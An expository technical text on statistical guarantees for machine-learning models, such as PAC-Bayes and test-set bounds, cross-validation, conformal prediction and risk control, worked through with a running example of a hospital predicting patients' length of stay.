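Defenders of training-set bounds value them mainly as theory. A test-set bound can show that a network's error is low, but not why the network generalised when it could have memorised its training set. A low training-set bound identifies a property of the network that is sufficient for low error, such as a short description or a tolerance for noise in the weights.

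*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses a bound this way to study why larger language models do better on new text. When developers increase model size and training data together, the number of weights per training token stays roughly constant. The bound also depends on the variance of the loss from token to token and the performance lost when the weights are rounded, both of which fall as models grow.

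A bound far above the true error can explain only part of the model's success, and the property it relies on may have little to do with the rest. Bazinet and colleagues cite evidence that bounds based on the size of the weights are sometimes negatively correlated with performance on new cases. Changing the property in an experiment gives better evidence of whether it matters. Göring and colleagues altered training so that cases of the same class no longer had similar features. The network still reached 100% accuracy on its training set but no longer generalised.

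Developers can also train a model by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound instead of the training error. The bound holds for every posterior at once, so it is still valid for the one that training selects. Minimising the bound favours models that stay accurate when noise is added to their weights.

### Combining training and test data

Some bounds hold out part of the data but still allow it to be used for training. One method trains the prior on the first part and computes the PAC-Bayes bound on the second, while the posterior may use both. Suppose the hospital trains a prior on 5,000 patients, and the other 5,000 move the posterior only slightly, to a relative entropy of 2. With an error of 5% on the second group, the bound is 6.5%. If the hospital left the model unchanged and tested it on the second group, the exact bound for the same error would be 5.5%. Training on the second group is therefore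 worthwhile only if it lowers the error by more than it widens the margin.

*Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) describes a more refined combination, which trains a reference model on one half of the data and bounds that model's error on the other half with the exact binomial bound. PAC-Bayes then bounds only the difference in loss between the final model and the reference. For right-or-wrong predictions, this difference is −1, 0 or 1. If the two models are similar, it is nearly always 0, so its variance is small, which a suitable bound can use to give a tighter result. The method also repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the results, so both halves are used for training and testing.

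If the hospital has unlabelled patients, it can use the disagreement argument instead. It trains one model on 8,000 patients, tests it on the other 2,000 and finds an error of 5%. It then trains a second model on all 10,000 and runs both models on 5,000 recent patients whose outcomes it doesn't know yet. Suppose the models disagree on 2% of these patients. The first model's error is at most 6.0% and the disagreement rate is at most 2.4%, each with 97.5% confidence, so the second model's error is at most about 8.5% with 95% confidence. This bound is looser than the first model's, even though the second model is probably slightly better.

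### Cross-validation

Cross-validation is the most common way to use every label for both training and testing. The hospital divides its 10,000 patients into five folds of 2,000. It trains five models, each on four of the folds, and tests each one on the fold left out of its training. The cross-validation error is the average of the five test errors.

Each fold is a valid test set for its own model, so the earlier bounds apply to the five models separately. If each model has a test error of 5%, its exact upper bound at 99% confidence is about 6.25%. By the union bound, all five bounds hold together with 95% confidence, so the average true error of the five models is at most 6.25% with the same confidence. The five test errors depend on one another, because any two models share 6,000 of their 8,000 training patients, and each patient used to test one model was also used to train the other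 four. The results therefore can't be treated as 500 errors in 10,000 independent cases, which would give a bound of 5.4%.

An extreme case shows how strong this dependence can be. Suppose exactly 200 of 400 patients stayed longer than a week, and the training method ignores all the inputs and predicts whichever outcome is more common in the training data. Cross-validation with one patient per fold leaves out each patient in turn. Leaving out a patient with a long stay makes short stays the majority, so the method wrongly predicts a short stay for that patient, and it makes the opposite mistake when the patient left out had a short stay. The cross-validation error is therefore 100%, although any fixed prediction would be wrong for only half the population if long and short stays are equally common. If 201 patients had stayed longer than a week, the cross-validation error would have been just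 under 50%.

Two well-known methods give intervals that allow for dependence between folds, but for different quantities. Bayle and colleagues (2020) proved that the cross-validation error is approximately normally distributed in large samples if the training method is stable, meaning that changing one training case has little effect on the losses. Their interval covers the average true error of the models trained on the folds. Usually nobody deploys these models, because the final model is trained on all the data.

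Bates and colleagues (2023) used nested cross-validation to build confidence intervals for the error of the final fitted model. The method repeats cross-validation inside each training set to estimate how far the cross-validation error typically is from the fitted model's error. In their simulations, the intervals had roughly the right coverage where the usual ones were too narrow, but the method has no finite-sample guarantee. They also showed that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the fitted model.

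### The error of a training algorithm

That average over possible training sets differs from the true error R of one fitted model. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, call it the risk of the algorithm, which is the expected true error of the model that the algorithm produces from a random training set of size n. The hospital needs to know the error of the model it will use. Someone who publishes a new training method is making a claim about the algorithm, because other people will run it on their own data.

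Luo and Barber prove that the second kind of claim is much harder to support. They consider black-box tests, which can run the algorithm as often as they like, on real or invented data, but can't inspect how it works. The test has N labelled cases and certifies that the algorithm's risk is below a threshold τ. It must be valid for every algorithm and population, so if the risk is τ or more, it may issue a certificate with probability at most δ. For losses with a known maximum, the probability that it certifies an algorithm with risk r below τ is then at most

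δ·(1 + (τ′ − r)/(R_max − τ′))^(N/n), where τ′ = τ·(1 + (1/δ − 1)/N).

Here R_max is the highest true error any model could have on the population, and τ′ must be below it. The theorem also assumes infinitely many possible cases, since otherwise a test with unlimited computing time could try every training set.

Suppose the hospital wants to certify that its algorithm, trained on 8,000 patients, has a risk below 10%. It has 10,000 labelled patients, and R_max is 1. Even if every model the algorithm produced were perfect, the hospital's chance of obtaining a 95% certificate would be at most 5.7%, barely more than the 5% chance allowed for a false certificate. To be sure of certifying a perfect algorithm, it would need at least 28 times as many patients as each training run uses, or about 227,000.

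A simple test almost reaches this limit when n and N are large. It splits the data into separate batches of n + 1 cases, trains on n of them and tests on the one left over. The test results are independent, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution with the algorithm's risk as the error rate. Certifying a risk below 10% takes about 29 results without an error, as it would for any fixed model, but each result here requires its own training set. Luo and Barber show that cross-validation, resampling or invented data can reduce the amount of data needed by very little.

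The reason resembles the argument about rare enormous errors. Suppose an algorithm normally produces a perfect model, but produces one that is always wrong if its training data include a patient with a certain rare combination of laboratory values. If one patient in 8,000 has this combination, 63% of training sets of 8,000 include such a patient, so the algorithm's risk is 63%. Yet 29% of datasets of 10,000 include no such patient, and every model trained on patients from one of these datasets would be perfect. Testing the algorithm on invented patients would reveal the fault only if the tester invented one with the right combination. But a hospital that already has a perfect model can easily certify it, because the bound is 0.15% if the model makes no errors on 2,000 held-out patients.

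Luo and Barber prove that when the loss has no maximum, a valid test certifies a good algorithm with probability at most δ, no matter how much data there is.

Assuming that the algorithm is stable helps only if the assumption is very strong. If leaving out one training case changes the expected loss on a new case by much less than 1/n, nearly all training sets produce models with about the same true error, and testing one model is enough. But if the assumption allows average changes as large as 2B/n, the limit on certification is the same as with no stability assumption. The hospital also can't easily check the assumption, because black-box tests of stability have similar limits, as Kim and Barber proved in 2023. So if the hospital retrains its model every month, it needs to test February's model even if January's did well.

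## Guarantees for a single prediction

An upper bound of 2.75 days on the mean error doesn't show how far off the model may be for the next patient. A nurse who books a bed for one patient needs a limit on the error in that patient's prediction. No useful limit can be certain to hold, but the hospital can use its test errors to find a level that most future errors, say 95%, will stay below.

### A limit that most errors stay below

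Suppose the 13th-largest of the 400 test errors is 7.5 days and the 20th-largest is 5.2 days. Let ε be the share of future errors that the hospital will allow to exceed the limit, here 5%. The order-statistic bound uses the k-th largest test error as the limit. Here k is the largest whole number for which the binomial probability of k − 1 or fewer events in n cases, each with probability ε, is at most δ.

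Let q be the unknown error size that exactly 5% of future errors exceed. The k-th largest test error is too low a bound only if it is below q, which means at most k − 1 test errors exceed q. Each test error exceeds q with probability 5%, independently of the others, so the number that do is binomial. With 400 patients, the probability of 12 or fewer is 3.6%, and of 13 or fewer is 6.1%. The hospital can therefore use k = 13 and report, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of future errors will exceed 7.5 days.

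The hospital takes this limit from its test results, but it needs no correction for doing so, because the proof concerns only q, which is a fixed number. The bound also doesn't need the 30-day cap. It works for errors of any size, because even an error of a million days would only be first in the list, whereas an upper bound on the mean requires a known maximum. However, the bound doesn't limit the size of the remaining 5% of errors.

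Mirasierra, Mammarella and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction error quantification through probabilistic scaling*, give a simple rule for planning such a test. Take

N ≥ (7.47/ε)·ln(1/δ)

test cases and use the k-th largest error, where k is εN/2 rounded down. For 5% and 95% confidence, this means 448 cases and the 11th-largest error. The rule is cautious: the hospital's 10th-largest error out of 400 would be too low in only 0.4% of test sets. The smallest test that works has 59 cases and uses the largest error as the limit, but a single unusual case can make that limit very high.

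The required number of cases, N, grows only logarithmically with 1/δ, so reducing δ from 5% to one in a million raises N only from 448 to 2,065. To allow for choosing among m models, Mirasierra and colleagues use a union bound, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(m/δ). With 100 candidate models, the hospital would need 1,136 cases rather than 448.

A single limit for all patients can be too high for some and too low for others. Mirasierra and colleagues simulated a quantity whose randomness depended on the input. Their method gave a limit of 10.77 everywhere, while the exact 95% limit ranged from 3.4 for the most predictable inputs to 13.4 for the least predictable. They correct this by dividing each test error by an estimate of the typical error for that kind of input, finding the k-th largest ratio, and multiplying it by the estimate for each new case. A poor estimate makes the limits fit individual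 cases less well, but at most 5% of future errors still exceed them.

### Limits for one case, a batch or all future cases

The hospital may care only about the next patient or the next 30. Hult, Zachariah and Stoica (2023), in *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation*, calculate limits for a batch of any size. They argue that if the test cases and the batch come from the same population, every interleaving of their errors in one sorted list is equally likely. One can then count the orderings in which too many of the batch's errors exceed the k-th largest test error.

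A test on 150 city blocks of a model of Californian house prices found a mean absolute error of about $35,000. At 90% confidence, the upper limit on the error for a single new block was close to $80,000. The limit was $70,000 for 80% of the next 30 blocks and $60,000 for 80% of all future blocks. It is higher for the next 30 blocks than for all future blocks because a small batch can, by chance, contain unusually many hard cases.

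Plotting the limit against the confidence level can show differences that the mean does not. When Hult and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a mild penalty on large weights, the 99th percentile of the losses fell but the 95th percentile rose. Separate curves for overestimates and underestimates are also useful, since a patient who stays longer than predicted may cause the hospital more trouble than one who leaves early.

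### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, gives a range of plausible outcomes for each new case. In the split version, developers train the model on one set of cases and use a separate calibration set to decide how wide the ranges should be. The hospital's 400 test patients can serve as the calibration set.

To cover the next patient's stay with probability 1 − α, the hospital

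1. computes the absolute error for each of the n calibration patients;
2. sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes number (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up;
3. reports the prediction for the next patient plus or minus that error.

For α = 5%, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 0.95 × 401 = 380.95, so the hospital takes the 381st-smallest error, which is the 20th-largest and equals 5.2 days. If the model predicts 8 days, the interval runs from 2.8 to 13.2 days.

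The proof assumes only that the next patient is no different in kind from the calibration patients. The next patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 401 in the combined list. It exceeds the hospital's 20th-largest error only if it is among the 20 largest of the 401, and the probability of that is 20/401, just under 5%. Ties can only lower this probability.

The guarantee doesn't require independent cases, only exchangeable ones, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. For example, cases drawn without replacement from a finite archive are exchangeable but not independent. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the rank that the 95% procedure selects is larger than the number of calibration errors, so the interval has to include every possible outcome.

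For classification, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The result is a set of classes rather than an interval. If the model is poor, the intervals or sets are still valid, but they are large.

### Coverage on average and coverage from one calibration set

The 95% probability in split conformal prediction is taken over two random draws, the calibration set and the next patient. But the hospital draws its calibration set once and then uses the same 5.2 days for thousands of patients. It cares about the share of those patients whose stays fall within the interval, and this share depends on which 400 patients it drew for calibration.

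*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits Vovk with working out the distribution of this share in 2012. If the calibration cases are independent and their errors have a continuous distribution, the coverage from a random calibration set that uses the k-th largest error follows

Beta(n + 1 − k, k).

If the limit on a prediction's error is the k-th largest of n held-out errors, the share of the population with a smaller error varies like the k-th largest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. This share follows a beta distribution, which also gives the exact binomial bound.

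For the hospital's conformal interval, the distribution is Beta(381, 20). Its mean is 95.0%, but 5% of calibration sets give a coverage below 93.1% and another 5% give one above 96.7%. The order-statistic bound uses the same list of errors more cautiously:

| | Conformal interval | Order-statistic bound |
|---|---|---|
| Error used as the limit | 20th-largest, 5.2 days | 13th-largest, 7.5 days |
| Coverage averaged over calibration sets | 95.0% | 96.8% |
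| Calibration sets with coverage below 95% | 47% | 3.6% |

So a "95%" conformal interval covers less than 95% of future patients for nearly half of all calibration sets. This is harmless with 400 calibration patients, because the shortfall is rarely more than two percentage points. With 19, however, coverage falls below 85% for 5% of calibration sets. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the beta distribution to find how many calibration cases a given level of confidence requires. To be 95% confident that a nominal 95% interval covers at least 94% of future patients, the hospital would need about 1,400 calibration patients.

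The beta distribution doesn't apply to full conformal prediction, which uses all the labelled cases for both training and calibration and retrains the model for every candidate outcome. Full conformal prediction keeps the guarantee on average, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that, when the inputs are continuous, a scoring rule exists for which roughly 5% of large datasets give intervals that cover no future cases. That rule is artificial, and ordinary ones may avoid the problem, but a hospital that wants assurance about its own calibration set can get it from the split version without further assumptions.

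### Coverage for each patient

Neither the conformal interval nor the order-statistic bound guarantees 95% coverage for a particular kind of patient. Suppose the interval of plus or minus 5.2 days covers 98% of patients under 80 but only 86% of those over 80, who make up a quarter of the population. Overall coverage is 0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 86% = 95%, so the guarantee holds even though the interval misses about one in seven of the older patients.

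If there are only a few groups and they are named in advance, the hospital can calibrate each one separately. If 100 of the 400 patients are over 80, it uses the 5th-largest error among those 100 for patients over 80, and the 15th-largest error among the other 300 for everyone else. Both groups then get 95% coverage on average, but coverage varies more between calibration sets for smaller groups.

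A useful coverage guarantee can't extend to individual patients. Suppose a method guaranteed 95% coverage for every possible patient record in every population. Take any record x with continuous laboratory values, which no other patient will share exactly, and any stay, such as 27 days. Consider a second population that is the same as the hospital's except that a tiny share of patients have exactly the record x and stay exactly 27 days. In that population, the method's interval for x must include 27 days at least 95% of the time. But a sample of 400 calibration patients would almost never include one of these rare patients, so the hospital can't tell the two populations apart. The interval for x must therefore include 27 days at least 95% of the time in the hospital's own population too, and the same holds for any other stay.

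The same goes for every record and every stay. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* concludes that such a method can do no better than one that ignores the data, reports every possible outcome 95% of the time and reports nothing otherwise. Scaling the interval by an estimated typical error usually makes coverage more similar across patients, but doesn't guarantee it for each one. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore argues that users of a conformal method need to measure how far it is from equal coverage.

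### Converting between a mean and a quantile

A bound on the mean gives only a weak limit on large errors through Markov's inequality. If the mean is at most 2.75 days, the inequality guarantees that at most 5% of errors reach 2.75/0.05 = 55 days. This limit is useless because no error can exceed 30 days. The order-statistic bound gives 7.5 days from the same patients.

Mirasierra and colleagues discuss a sharper version, which applies Markov's inequality to the squared error. If the root-mean-square error is s, at most a share ε of errors reach s/√ε. In the hospital's test, s is about 3.84 days. If that were the true value, at most 5% of errors would reach 17.2 days. This limit is still more than twice 7.5 days, and it ignores the uncertainty in s. Markov's inequality is loose because it must hold even for a population in which every error is either zero or exactly at the limit.

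In the other direction, a quantile bound gives a mean bound only if the errors have a known maximum. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of errors exceed 7.5 days. In the worst case, 5% of errors are 30 days and all the rest are 7.5 days, so

R ≤ 0.95 × 7.5 + 0.05 × 30 = 8.6 days.

If B were 365 days, the same calculation would give 25.4 days, and with no maximum it would give no bound. Even with B = 30, the result is three times Gaffke's bound of 2.75 days. Most of this gap comes from using only one quantile. Anderson's method in effect does the conversion for all quantiles at once, which lowers the bound to just under 4.24 days.

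A hospital that wants both a mean and a quantile bound should therefore compute each from the test errors directly, at 97.5% confidence.

### Using a mean bound to choose a setting

Besides measuring a finished model, the hospital can use a mean bound to decide how cautiously to use it. Suppose the model produces an uncertainty score with each forecast, and staff review every forecast whose score is above a cut-off. The loss is 1 if a forecast is off by more than 5 days and nobody reviewed it, and 0 otherwise. The hospital wants to review as few forecasts as possible while keeping such unreviewed errors to at most 3% of patients.

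Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, solve this kind of problem with an upper confidence bound. The hospital starts with the strictest cut-off, at which staff review everything, and loosens it step by step. At each step it computes the exact 95% bound on the rate of unreviewed errors, and stops before the bound exceeds 3%. With 6 unreviewed errors among the 400 patients the bound is 2.9%, and with 7 it is 3.3%. The hospital therefore uses the loosest cut-off that leaves 6 errors unreviewed.

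The hospital can try many cut-offs on the same patients without a union bound, because loosening the cut-off can only increase the true rate of unreviewed errors. There is therefore one borderline cut-off at which the true rate is exactly 3%. The hospital can choose a looser cut-off than this only if the confidence bound at the borderline is too low, which happens in at most 5% of calibration sets.

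The order-statistic bound is the special case in which the setting is the width of an interval and the loss is 1 when the outcome falls outside it. For losses of varying size, Bates and colleagues compared several bounds and recommended the betting bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. The argument works with any valid bound, so the hospital could now use Gaffke's bound.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, replaces the confidence bound with a much smaller correction. It chooses the loosest setting for which

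(sum of the n losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B is the largest value the next patient's unknown loss could take. If the hospital knew that loss, it could choose the setting using all 401 patients and make their average loss at most α. The next patient is equally likely to be any of the 401, so the expected loss would also be at most α. Using B in place of the unknown loss can only make the setting stricter, which can only reduce the loss.

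For the hospital, the condition is (errors + 1)/401 ≤ 0.03, which allows 11 unreviewed errors instead of 6. Staff therefore review fewer forecasts, but the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. If no two scores are equal, the true rate of unreviewed errors exceeds 3% for about 46% of calibration sets, compared with 4.4% for the method of Bates and colleagues.

The average guarantee is at least fairly tight. If the losses vary smoothly with the setting, the expected loss is no more than 2B/(n + 1) below the target, which is half a percentage point for the hospital. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, aiming for a model that missed 10% of polyp pixels on average. They calibrated it on 1,000 images in each of 1,000 random splits of the data. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between splits, partly because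 each rate was measured on only 781 other images.

The appropriate guarantee depends on how often someone recalibrates. A company that calibrates a separate model for each of 500 hospitals may care mainly about the average across them. A single hospital that calibrates once has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee, because it gets only one draw of calibration data.

### When a stricter setting can increase the loss

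Both methods require that the loss never rises as the setting becomes stricter. Many natural losses don't meet this condition. Suppose the hospital wants to limit the error rate among the unreviewed forecasts, rather than among all patients. One cut-off might leave 300 forecasts unreviewed, with 9 errors, a rate of 3.0%. A stricter cut-off might remove 50 correct forecasts from this group and no errors, which raises the rate to 3.6%. For such losses, conformal risk control can fail almost completely, with an expected loss close to B.

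In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) drop the requirement by testing, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that its true risk is above α. They compute a p-value for each hypothesis and keep the settings whose hypotheses they reject, using a correction that limits the chance of any false rejection to δ. With 95% confidence, every setting they keep has a true risk of at most α, so the user can choose among them by any other criterion, even on the same data.

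The simplest correction is the union bound. For the hospital's target of 3% of all patients and 20 candidate cut-offs, it allows only 3 unreviewed errors at each cut-off. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this loss. The tester orders the settings before seeing the data, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first that fails. The tester can approve an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. With a well-chosen order, the hospital can again allow 6 errors, but if an unpromising setting comes early, the test may stop before it reaches any useful ones.

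| Method | Loss must never rise as the setting gets stricter | What stays at or below 3% | Unreviewed errors allowed in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | yes | the true rate, for at least 95% of calibration sets | 6 |
| Learn then Test, fixed order | no | the true rate, for at least 95% of calibration sets | 6 |
| Learn then Test, union bound over 20 cut-offs | no | the true rate, for at least 95% of calibration sets | 3 |
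| Conformal risk control | yes | the average true rate over calibration sets | 11 |

*HyPAC*, the method for dividing labelling work between language models and people, applies the same idea to two cut-offs at once. Zeng and colleagues use the normal approximation for the upper bound by default, so the guarantee is approximate unless the user substitutes a finite-sample bound. Two cut-offs also produce a curve of borderline pairs instead of one borderline point, so a tester who wants to rely on the argument for a single point should test the pairs in an order fixed in advance.

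Several papers from 2026 extend the average guarantee to losses that can rise as the setting gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* compares two existing repairs. One replaces each case's loss with its highest value at that setting or any stricter one, and applies conformal risk control as usual. This keeps the finite-sample guarantee but can force a very strict setting. The other makes the same replacement in the average loss. This gives a lower curve, but the method compares it with α without the finite-sample correction.

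*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) relies on stability instead. If leaving out one calibration case hardly changes the loss from the chosen setting, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most a small allowance. For an arbitrary loss between 0 and 1, the proven allowance is large. With 101 possible settings, it is about 12 percentage points for 400 calibration cases and 2.5 points for 10,000. This bound also requires a setting at which the loss is always zero.

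For the error rate among unreviewed forecasts, Angelopoulos proves a smaller allowance,

2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K]/(n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places the cut-off moves in the ranked list when one case is left out. If K averages 2 and α is 5%, the allowance is 0.95 points for 400 cases. It has to be divided by the share of forecasts that go unreviewed, a step missing from the paper's final formula, so with three-quarters unreviewed it becomes 1.3 points. Users have to estimate the average of K, for example with the bootstrap, which makes the guarantee approximate.

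*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) extends the approach to agents that choose actions. For these agents, the setting changes which actions they take rather than the loss from a given action, and again the expected loss does not necessarily fall as the setting becomes more cautious.

### Formal verification

All these guarantees allow some failures, and none identifies the patients for whom the model will fail. Formal verification instead proves that a model has a stated property for every input in a region. For an image classifier, the usual property is that the predicted class is the same for every image within a small distance of a given image. The proof requires no sampling and has no failure probability, and it covers inputs that no test set would contain.

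To prove a property of a model's predictions, someone has to write the property in a form that a program can check. The hospital could try to prove that every prediction is between 0 and 30 days, or that changing any laboratory value by 1% never changes a prediction by more than half a day. A model can satisfy both properties and still be wrong about a patient. The hospital can't prove that predictions are within 5 days of the actual stay, because no formula gives the actual stay for each patient record.

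Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, combine formal verification with test-set bounds. Suppose a proof shows that a classifier makes no errors in some region of inputs, and we know what share of future cases will fall there. If that share is one half, their formula reduces Hoeffding's 95% margin for 400 test cases from 6.1 to 5.0 percentage points. Testers would have to estimate the share from data, a problem the paper mostly leaves to future work. The proof also has to assume the correct label for every input in the region, including inputs that nobody has labelled.
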